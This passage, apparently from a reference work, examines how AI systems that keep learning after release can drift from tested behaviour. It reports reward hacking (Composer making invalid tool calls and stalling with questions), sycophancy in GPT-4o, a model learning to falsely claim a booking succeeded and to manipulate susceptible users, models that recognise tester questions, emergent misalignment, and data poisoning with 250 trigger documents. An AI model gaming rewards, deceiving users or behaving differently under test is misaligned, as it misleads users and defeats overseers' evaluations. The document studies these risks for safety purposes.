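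The method is meant to avoid the need to simulate users. Developers can copy a programmer's files and tools fairly accurately, but the programmer, who gives vague instructions and changes plans halfway through, is much harder to simulate. Training on real users eliminates this source of mismatch between training and use, as Jackson and colleagues argue, but the reward may still not measure what users want, and Composer twice learned to exploit the difference.

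In the first exploit, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Tool calls are the commands it uses to read a file or run a program, and the training system originally discarded any example with an invalid one. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20 percent chance of completing a task. An attempt with only valid calls then earns −0.6 on average, while an attempt with an invalid call earns 0. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they found the exploit, but they fixed it by counting invalid calls as failures.

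The second problem was harder to tell from good behaviour, because Cursor wants Composer to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, and the reward kept favouring this however often it asked. The share of responses containing an edit started to fall sharply. Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate.

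This second case also affects how to read the A/B results, because a model that avoids difficult edits will have a larger share of its edits accepted. The 2.28 percent gain is therefore convincing only if Composer still attempted as many difficult edits as before.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that real-time training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, but they think a model is less likely to get away with it. In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code will complain, which turns each exploit into a bug report. This works best when the user can see the fault. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so if somebody discovers a security hole a month later, it is too late to affect the reward for the edit that caused it.

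The test suites run before release could also miss a change in a model's communication style or in how much effort it puts into a task. Cursor said of a later model, Composer 2.5, that existing benchmarks don't measure these very well, though both matter to users.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as models take on longer tasks, because users will return only every few hours to judge finished work. Each judgement should be more informative, but the company will wait longer for it. They are also considering versions of Composer for particular organisations. Sample efficiency would matter more for these versions, because a single organisation produces far less data than all of Cursor's users together.

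SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor took its new name at the end of November. The results above predate the sale, and the new owner may have changed the retraining cycle.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked too much

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively agreeable. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with its own training and testing, rather than retraining it every few hours. But user feedback contributed to this failure too.

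The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

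A click straight after an answer is a poor reward by Silver and Sutton's standard, because it records how the user feels about advice before anyone has followed it. The user might have clicked quite differently a month later.

Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard question sets, but none of the sets used to approve a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. This was weak evidence that the update was safe, because the update had trained the model to win users' approval, which the A/B test also measured. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company chose the favourable results over their impressions and released the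 update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early use and reading feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the faulty model for roughly four days after the full release.

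Tay had lasted less than a day. Its failures were public and obviously offensive, while GPT-4o's occurred in private conversations with people who often enjoyed them. OpenAI could at least go back to a specific earlier version. With a five-hour cycle, a company that took two days to notice a fault would already have released nine or ten more checkpoints, several of which might have the same fault.

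OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a release over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. These measures all take time before release, and a five-hour cycle would leave little of it.

### Notes, shared memories and rewritten instructions

ChatGPT and Claude also learn from their users without changes to their weights, because the software inserts a summary of past conversations at the start of each new one. Companies can also let many agents share what each has learned.

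Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested a shared memory made by their own company. In their experiment, a language model plays a bank employee who helps a simulated customer and has to find the right rules among about 700 policy documents. An attempt succeeds if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. Afterwards the model writes a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it can look up later. In one version, the only feedback is whether the attempt succeeded, while in another the feedback after a failure also includes the correct sequence of actions.

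Each model made four attempts at each of 97 tasks. The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No memory | Told only whether it succeeded | Shown the correct actions after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

With corrections, Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on its first attempt and 48 on its fourth. Some tasks therefore needed only one failed attempt and one correction, whereas Tab trains on the responses to millions of requests. The notes also helped models that hadn't written them. Mistral's success rate rose to 28.9 percent when it read Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose to 31.4 percent when it read Mistral's, even though Sonnet is much the stronger model.

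The memory may simply have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, that the rules describe situations instead of naming tasks, and that another model can use them. But the other model faced the same 97 tasks, so this doesn't settle the matter. The memory also hardly helped with new tasks. Success rates on first attempts were about the same as without a memory, even though by the later tasks it already held lessons from most of the others. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each task depends on its own rule. The feedback in the experiment was also always correct, which real customers' feedback would not be.

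A shared memory can spread a lesson faster than retraining can, because every connected agent can retrieve a note as soon as the system accepts it, without a new checkpoint or a round of tests. In this experiment, software filtered the notes and no person reviewed them.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, studied what happens when an agent's tasks change. They compared three learning methods on Gemini 3.6 Flash, using blocks of 50 tasks such as querying a database, carrying out science experiments in a text world, or calling software tools for a user. ReasoningBank stores a note after each task and retrieves the most similar one for the next. GEPA rewrites a section of the model's standing instructions. Meta-Harness can change the instructions, the notes and the program that runs the agent.

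The results are in percentage points, averaged over four sequences of tasks. The model's average score without any learning was 62 percent.

| Method | Gain on a type of task just after practising it | Loss on other types | Overall gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

One sequence of tasks resembles Composer's trouble with questions. In the first 50 tasks, users left out information that the agent had to ask for. In the next 50, users supplied everything and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. GEPA raised the agent's score on requests with missing information from about 54 to 69 percent after the first block, but the score fell back to 56 percent after the second. GEPA had replaced a general rule to ask with a general rule to act without asking, when the agent needed to know which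 rule applied to each request.

Separate notes didn't solve this problem, because the two kinds of request used almost the same words. At the end, ReasoningBank gave the agent a note from the wrong kind of task in 52 percent of cases with missing information. Instructions can also lower an agent's score on tasks it hasn't practised yet. After 100 database tasks, GEPA's instructions told the agent to explore and verify everything first, and its score on requests with missing information fell by 6.8 points.

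### Weights that change during a conversation

A model can only use notes by drawing on what it already understands, and it has to find the right note. Some researchers therefore want the model's weights to change as it reads. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two such designs from Google researchers, Titans and Hope.

Titans, published at the end of 2024, adds a small memory network to a language model. The network learns to connect a key k, such as a person's name, with a value v, such as that person's job. Leaving out a term that carries over part of the previous change, the update to its weights M is

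M ← (1 − a)M − b∇‖M(k) − v‖²

The last part measures the error in the memory's output, so surprising information changes the weights more. The size of the change depends on b, and a sets how quickly old information fades. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0 and should be 1, with a = 0 and b = 0.25. The first encounter with the information moves it to 0.5 and the second to 0.75. The second change is half as large because the information is now less surprising. Ordinary training sets up this update process in advance, so Titans has a slow outer loop and a fast inner loop, as MAML does.

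Hope extends the idea to most of the model. Some layers update often and others rarely, so that new information can gradually pass into the slower, more stable ones. In one experiment, models learned two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its context window largely lost the first language when it learned the second. A version with three layers of memory that updated at different rates kept nearly all of what it had learned.

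These results come from small models. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest built entirely on the Hope design had 1.3 billion. The researchers also fitted part of the Hope design to an existing Llama model with about 8 billion. Patel's rough figure for a leading model is 5 trillion, more than 600 times as many as the Llama model.

Serving many users is another obstacle. A company normally loads one set of weights and uses it to answer many people at once. If the weights change for each person, it has to store and run each set separately. An 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and 100 users could share one copy. If every weight differed for every user, they would need 1.6 terabytes. Titans needs less storage per user than Hope because only its memory network changes, while nearly all of Hope's weights can change. Both also have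 to calculate updates while they answer, which a frozen model doesn't.

According to the essay, from the first half of 2026, no leading model could learn this way. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had said that future Gemini models might use Titans, but no developer is known to have put it into a leading product since. The essay predicts that companies will start with updates calculated separately and shared among many users, much as Cursor already does. A large company might later pay for its own version of a model, which would keep learning from its code, documents and internal messages.

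## 2023 to 2026: how little experience changes a tested model

Cursor's Composer can change every five hours, and an agent with a shared memory can change after a single failure, so a test result may soon be out of date. How much this matters depends on how much experience it takes to change the behaviour that passed the test, such as refusing to help with a crime. Since 2023 researchers have measured that amount by training finished models on small sets of examples and retesting them.

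### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to prepare it for a particular job. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on popular collections of ordinary questions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness. The table shows how often an answer got the highest harmfulness score.

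| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, general instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly, general instructions | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct, questions about images | 0% | 18.8% |

Each model went through the data only once, but each dataset contains well over 10,000 examples, far more than a handful. Qi and colleagues suggest that the new training may overwrite what the model had learned about refusing, or that practice at being helpful may work against refusals. Larger and noisier updates generally did more damage.

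Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca fine-tuning data helped only partly. With 250 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, but with 1,000 it was 22.1 percent, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

The experiment resembles what many businesses do when they adapt a model, but both models are now old. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by about 6.5 percent. The effect therefore persisted in models newer than those of 2023. The studies used different tests, so the smaller figure doesn't show that newer models are less affected.

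### From insecure code to threats

In a 2025 paper, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When they asked it about unrelated subjects, some of its answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Training on secure code did not have this effect. They called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against what the developers and users want. About 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight questions picked because they showed the effect well, compared with 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

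Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice also produces it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about car maintenance. When they asked the model for ten quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers without showing it examples. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so they infer that the model already had some representation of a badly behaved character that training only had to strengthen. The argument resembles the explanation of how training 13 numbers could improve a model's mathematics.

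To test the idea, they looked for patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger after the bad training. One of these patterns also appeared when the model read toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results with four open models. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as unsettled, because other researchers attribute the spread to the intentions the data imply or to the training process itself.

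The number of bad examples needed to cause misalignment depends on the subject. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share with wrong answers. A quarter (1,500) was enough for health advice, but code took three quarters (4,500). The internal pattern was already more active at 5 percent (300 examples), when the test of behaviour still showed no misalignment.

### Models and data that resist the effect

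Language models wrote most of the bad answers in these experiments. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful patterns, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same content did. A company that trains on its own models' answers therefore has more reason to worry about emergent misalignment than one that trains on novels.

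Training on insecure code also failed to make most open models misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 of them on 5,400 examples, twice each with different random seeds. Two became misaligned both times, three did so once, and seven never did. They asked the largest, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun.

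Both of the consistently affected models had more than 200 billion weights, but smaller models can be affected by other training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced the effect in a model with 14 billion weights by training it on risky financial advice. They found that the model treated openly harmful requests much as before, so a test of refusals would have missed the change, even though it would have detected the one in Qi's models.

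Schreiber and Goldstein saved a checkpoint every few steps to see when the misalignment began. After about 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 percent of the coding task, and its answers to unrelated questions had not measurably changed. Those answers got worse only as training continued. Across the seven affected runs, the last safe checkpoint came after roughly 1,000 to 4,600 examples and had learned 93 percent of the task on average. The researchers couldn't save checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they made its updates smaller by training it at 3 percent of the usual learning rate. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all the task performance.

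In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had less success when they varied the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned. Both results could be right if stopping early works by fitting the training data slightly less closely. A developer who insists on the last few percent of task performance may then have to accept the misalignment too.

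### 250 documents among billions of words

Attackers sometimes plant bad data in a training set to make the model misbehave, which is called data poisoning. Developers had some reason to think that large training sets would dilute the planted data, because researchers had assumed in earlier experiments that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. The attack never worked with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest models trained on more than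 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the planted examples taught a model to stop refusing requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In both experiments the models behaved normally without the trigger, so they would have passed an ordinary test.

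If products that learn from their users work the same way, doubling the number of honest users would not protect against a fixed number of hostile ones. But nobody has shown this for rewards based on clicks or ratings, and gibberish is simple to learn. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a planted behaviour, and they didn't test whether one would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

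*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that much of the effect might not survive. It describes planting a preference for one of two named things in much smaller models. After instruction training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40 percent of the planted effect, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent.

### Do better learners pick up bad habits faster?

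Larger language models generally learn more from the same number of examples. If this applies to bad behaviour too, progress in sample efficiency would make tested behaviour easier to change by accident.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) trained 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 5,000 examples each, of which 25 to 100 were bad. The larger models generally picked up more of the bad behaviour. This trend was statistically reliable for harmful answers and political bias, but not for writing insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. In one family, Gemma 2, the larger versions were less affected.

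Later experiments disagree about whether larger models are easier to corrupt. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that planting opinions about public figures worked for more of the figures in larger models. *PoisonForge* (2026) found no consistent relation with model size. With ten bad examples in a training set of about 1,000, the planted behaviour appeared in an average of 39 percent of the cases it was meant for, and scores on standard ability tests changed by less than one percentage point.

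| Experiment | Number of weights | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | more bad behaviour, except in Gemma 2 |
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6 to 13 billion | none visible |
| *Phantom Transfer* | 4 to 27 billion | more bad behaviour |
| *PoisonForge* | 2 to 32 billion | no consistent effect |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 4 to 671 billion | more misalignment |
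| *Computational Propaganda* | 0.065 to 1.3 billion | less of the effect left after instruction training |

Souly and colleagues' result is sometimes taken to mean that large models are easier to corrupt, which is true in the sense that the same 250 documents are a smaller share of their data. But the experiment didn't show that large models need fewer bad documents, since 100 weren't enough even for the largest. It would have missed a smaller reduction, say from 240 documents to 150, because it tried no numbers between 100 and 250.

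Even the results that favour the link may have another explanation, because, as Bowen and colleagues point out, safety training may be easier to remove from larger models. They suggest checking whether the trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour, since general sample efficiency would not explain that difference. As with Atari scores, they measured how much a model learned from a fixed set of examples, rather than how many examples each model needs to reach the same level.

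Size is only a proxy for sample efficiency. A more direct experiment would give the same misleading feedback to two learning methods, such as GRPO and SDPO, and count the attempts each needed before its behaviour changed. None of the six experiments in the table did this. The link between sample efficiency and faster corruption is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed.

### Approval from susceptible users

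In most of these experiments, somebody wrote the bad examples in advance. A system that learns from approval can discover bad behaviour by itself, as the GPT-4o and Composer cases showed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users. In each round, a chat model with 8 billion parameters talked to them, received the equivalent of thumbs up and thumbs down, and trained on the results.

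In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users who wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence rewarded the model for providing it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already been through safety training.

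Williams and colleagues then made only a small minority of users susceptible. Even when these were 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else reasonable advice. Someone who tested the model on 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 percent chance of including no susceptible ones. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

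The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples throughout training improved the model's test scores more than its behaviour. Using a second model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Language models played the users, and the susceptible ones had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real people give weaker clues. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their settings was unrealistic, but argue that a few users who reward harmful answers are enough to cause the problem. The training cycle is close to that of a product that learns from ratings. The GPT-4o episode confirms that a model can learn to flatter from real users' approval, though it doesn't show that the model singled out vulnerable people.

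### The goblins

The clearest case of spreading behaviour in a real product followed the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's verbal habits and found that its use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 percent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces most of the increase to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select for a more playful style.

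ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response in Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward for playful language. In 76 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because the company reused the model's answers as examples in later training. Each round made the model more likely to mention goblins, so the next set of examples contained more of them. Users who had never chosen the personality saw them too, like the customers in the earlier example who were given prices in euros without asking.

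OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. In its coding product, OpenAI instructed the model not to mention them. OpenAI hasn't published how many rewarded answers it took to start the habit, so the case shows that the effects of a narrow reward can spread in practice, but not how quickly.

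### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also change its behaviour by editing its notes and instructions. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, an agent using instructions rewritten by GEPA learned within 50 tasks to ask users for missing information, but had largely forgotten this after 50 more.

Meta-Harness, which can edit the agent's whole program, kept its gains. It was 9.5 points ahead after the first 50 tasks and 11.5 ahead at the end. This may be because it accepts an edit only if results improve on a separate set of current tasks, which limits how much a lesson drawn from an unlucky result can change. That check doesn't protect performance on other kinds of task. After the work moved from science experiments to software tools and then to databases, Meta-Harness's score fell by about 4.5 points on the science experiments and 3.4 points on the software tools.

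Chen and colleagues measured whether the agent completed its tasks, and did not test whether it still refused harmful ones. Their agents are close to products already in use, but the results are only indirect evidence about safety. The warning signs that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite are more directly about safety, but they include emergent misalignment and the goblins, which both came from training that a developer or researcher ran deliberately.

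### Undoing the damage

A few examples may also be enough to repair a model's behaviour after training has spoiled it. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 insecure programs and removed most of the visible effect with about 140 new examples. Training it on secure programs for 35 steps of four examples each reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Training it instead on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps.

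Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery. Their model returned to normal after 40 examples of sound financial advice, and a second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. Then they noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They used only one base model, but their result is a reason to check answer lengths in other recovery experiments, including OpenAI's.

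The repair can also be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of bad behaviour, all of it declined, but some was still above its original level after 180 steps. The model they had retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A tester who repeated only the questions that had revealed the problem would have concluded that both models were repaired.

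## How much time faster learning leaves to find and correct a fault

Wang and colleagues could repair their GPT-4o quickly because they had caused the damage themselves and knew what was wrong. With a product, somebody has to notice the fault first, and a system that learns quickly might expose many users to a fault before anyone notices it.

### The argument in steps

1. A system that needs fewer samples to learn a behaviour changes after less use.
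2. If many copies share what they learn, they collect those samples together, so a popular system changes sooner still.
3. To find a fault, people have to come across cases of it and then decide that something is wrong. Better learning algorithms don't automatically speed up either task.
4. Therefore people use a faulty system more before anyone corrects it.

A household robot that folds ten shirts a day needs 27 years to collect 100,000 attempts. If 100,000 such robots pool their experience, they collect a million attempts a day and reach 100,000 in 2.4 hours.

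The GPT-4o update shows that recognising a fault can take time even when there are many examples of it. OpenAI took two days after the full release to be sure that something was wrong, although the model's flattery was common throughout.

The conclusion in step 4 needs more support than steps 1 to 3 provide, as a little arithmetic shows.

### A simple timing model

The following model is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose people use a product r times a day, and the system needs n uses to learn a behaviour:

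learning time = n / r days

Now suppose the behaviour is a fault that appears in a share p of uses. Inspectors check a share q of all uses, picked at random, and need to see k cases before they act. They see p × q × r cases a day, so

detection time = k / (pqr) days

Suppose a system is used 1 million times a day, a fault occurs in 1 in 10,000 uses, and inspectors check 1 percent of uses and must see the fault five times to detect it. The fault then occurs 100 times a day on average and the inspectors see it once a day, so detection takes five days. A system that needs 10 million uses to learn the behaviour takes ten days, while one that needs 100,000 takes 2.4 hours.

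The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the faster learner.

| Change | Learning time | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.4 hours | 5 days |
| slower learner, n = 10 million | 10 days | 5 days |
| more traffic, r = 10 million | 14 minutes | 12 hours |
| more common fault, p = 1 in 100 | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours |
| rarer fault, p = 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.4 hours | 500 days |
| inspectors check every use, q = 100% | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours |
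| one case is enough, k = 1 | 2.4 hours | 1 day |

More traffic shortens both times equally, so it has no effect on their ratio:

learning time / detection time = npq / k

With the original values of p, q and k, the system learns the fault faster than people can detect it whenever n is below 5 million.

This assumes that inspection grows with traffic. Checking 1 percent of a million daily uses means 10,000 checks a day, so software would have to do most of the reading. If traffic rises tenfold and the company keeps checking 10,000 uses a day, detection still takes five days, but learning takes 14 minutes.

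### When faster learning does extra harm

So far the fault has been absent until the system has fully learned it. Suppose instead that it grows steadily, from nothing to 1 use in 10,000, over the learning period. On average:

| | Learns in 10 days | Learns in 2.4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors see the fifth case | on day 10 | on day 5 |
| Faulty answers by then | 500 | 500 |
| Faulty answers in the first week | 245 | 695 |

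The inspectors check one use in a hundred, so both systems give about 500 faulty answers before the inspectors have seen five. In general, if inspectors check a fraction q of uses and need to see k faulty answers, the system gives about k/q faulty answers by then, however fast it learns. If detection depends only on how many cases people see, faster learning brings the faulty answers sooner but doesn't increase their number.

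Faster learning leads to more faulty answers before the first review if people review at fixed times. If the company reviews its inspections once a week, the faster learner will have given almost three times as many faulty answers as the slower one by the first review.

A repair that takes a fixed time has a similar effect. A very slow learner might need a billion uses, or 1,000 days, to learn a fault. Its inspectors would see the fifth case on day 100, when the fault has reached only a tenth of its full strength. During a two-day repair, users would get about 20 more faulty answers, compared with 200 from the system that learned in 2.4 hours. The four-step argument therefore works when people's reaction time is fixed, as it was to some extent with GPT-4o.

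In the five days it takes to detect one fault, the faster system could learn 50 more behaviours one after another. Restoring an earlier version would also remove the useful behaviours learned since, but if the company keeps the current version, it has to work out which change caused the fault.

The totals also leave out how bad each case is. A company might tolerate 500 clumsy suggestions, but not 500 deleted customer databases.

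### Evaluations that expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to argue that learning during deployment is worrying. Before release, testers confirm that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes and writes secure code. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

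Over the next six months, CodeBot can change in three ways without an attacker being involved. It becomes more capable of carrying out break-ins by talking to security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. It also learns from arguments about its refusals. Suppose that 95 of every 100 users who object to a refusal are professionals with a legitimate purpose. A system that learns from users' satisfaction will find that giving in usually pleases people, and it will give in to the other five as well. CodeBot may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and to be more careful with them.

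The Oxford post describes such a test result as having a half-life. At a million uses a day in the timing model, a result that stays accurate for 10 million uses lasts ten days, and one that stays accurate for 100,000 uses lasts 2.4 hours. But behaviour may not change as steadily as the term "half-life" suggests. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, showed no misalignment until it had trained on more than about 1,000 examples of insecure code. A tester who saw no drift in the first week could not safely assume there would be none in the second.

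A system that learns from every conversation also learns from its tests, so with frequent retesting it might learn to pass them without becoming safer. Repairing the weights is also harder than correcting stored notes, because developers have no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

CodeBot is a thought experiment. The best evidence that refusals could weaken as CodeBot's do comes from Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that no frontier model was learning continually at scale in January 2026, and describes such learning as still fairly far off by AI standards. Products retrained every few hours, such as Cursor's, are narrower exceptions.

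### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers now do safety training and testing near the end of a model's development, so little can undo that work before people use the model. A 2026 LessWrong forum post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning will remove it.

Developers can choose their training tasks and remove those that reward bad habits. They have much less control over the jobs people give a system after release. If the system learns from those jobs, they become another phase of training with a different aim. The post compares this with how work changes people. Someone who bills by the hour may become less honest about time, and someone who negotiates for a living often gets better at manipulating others.

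Some developers filter dangerous material out of the text a model trains on. A frozen model can still look up some of that material, but it can absorb only a limited amount in one session, whereas a system that keeps learning could study the material for months. An attacker could also feed such a system harmful examples one at a time, which are harder to spot than a complete set submitted for fine-tuning.

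Testing becomes harder when a system's behaviour depends on months of memories. Testers can invent a memory of the right length, but it is much harder to invent a realistic history in which one event leads to another. For example, an agent might try a shortcut in March, receive praise for it in April and rely on it by June. Testers could instead examine copies of the system at regular intervals, but that is expensive. The post also suggests that companies may simply test without realistic memories and hope the results still apply.

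Some changes might need very few samples. An agent told to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where the two conflict, and may decide that one matters more. Until recently, such a conclusion was lost when the session ended. An agent that can store the conclusion keeps it, and agents that share a memory can all adopt it. In the timing model, n would then be close to 1. The experiment by Tablan and colleagues makes this mechanism plausible, because one model's notes improved another's work. But those notes were about banking rules, and nobody has shown that a change of goals spreads this way.

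According to the post, all these risks are much greater if the changes are unlimited and hidden in the weights than if they are limited and written in plain text. The post also expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make bad habits harder for a model to acquire.

### The case for letting systems keep learning

A frozen system can also become unsafe, because the world around it changes. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that a system should keep learning after release if it still receives a trustworthy reward and its surroundings are too complex for it to have found the best policy in training.

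They give four reasons why a fixed policy gets worse, which the warehouse cart can illustrate. The cart's driving changes its surroundings, for instance by wearing down the floor on the route it uses most. Other things change regardless of what the cart does, such as the battery's capacity or the workload at Christmas. The owner may start to care more about noise than speed. Eventually, something happens that never came up in training, such as a flood.

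Behdin and colleagues tested policies on a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. A fixed policy failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

Commercial systems that learn while in use include Cursor's Tab and one that the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced in 2021. Lyft's system learns from each match between a driver and a passenger. Every match moves a driver, which changes the options for the next passenger, so the system constantly alters the problem it has to solve. It brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue and improved pickup times. Lyft's engineers admitted that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can update itself. Before introducing it everywhere, they ran extensive trials that alternated between the old and new systems.

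Behdin and colleagues say that better sample efficiency before release doesn't solve the problem. A method developed after QT-Opt learned to grasp real objects from 5,000 samples, compared with QT-Opt's 580,000, but a robot trained that way still stops adapting once its makers freeze it.

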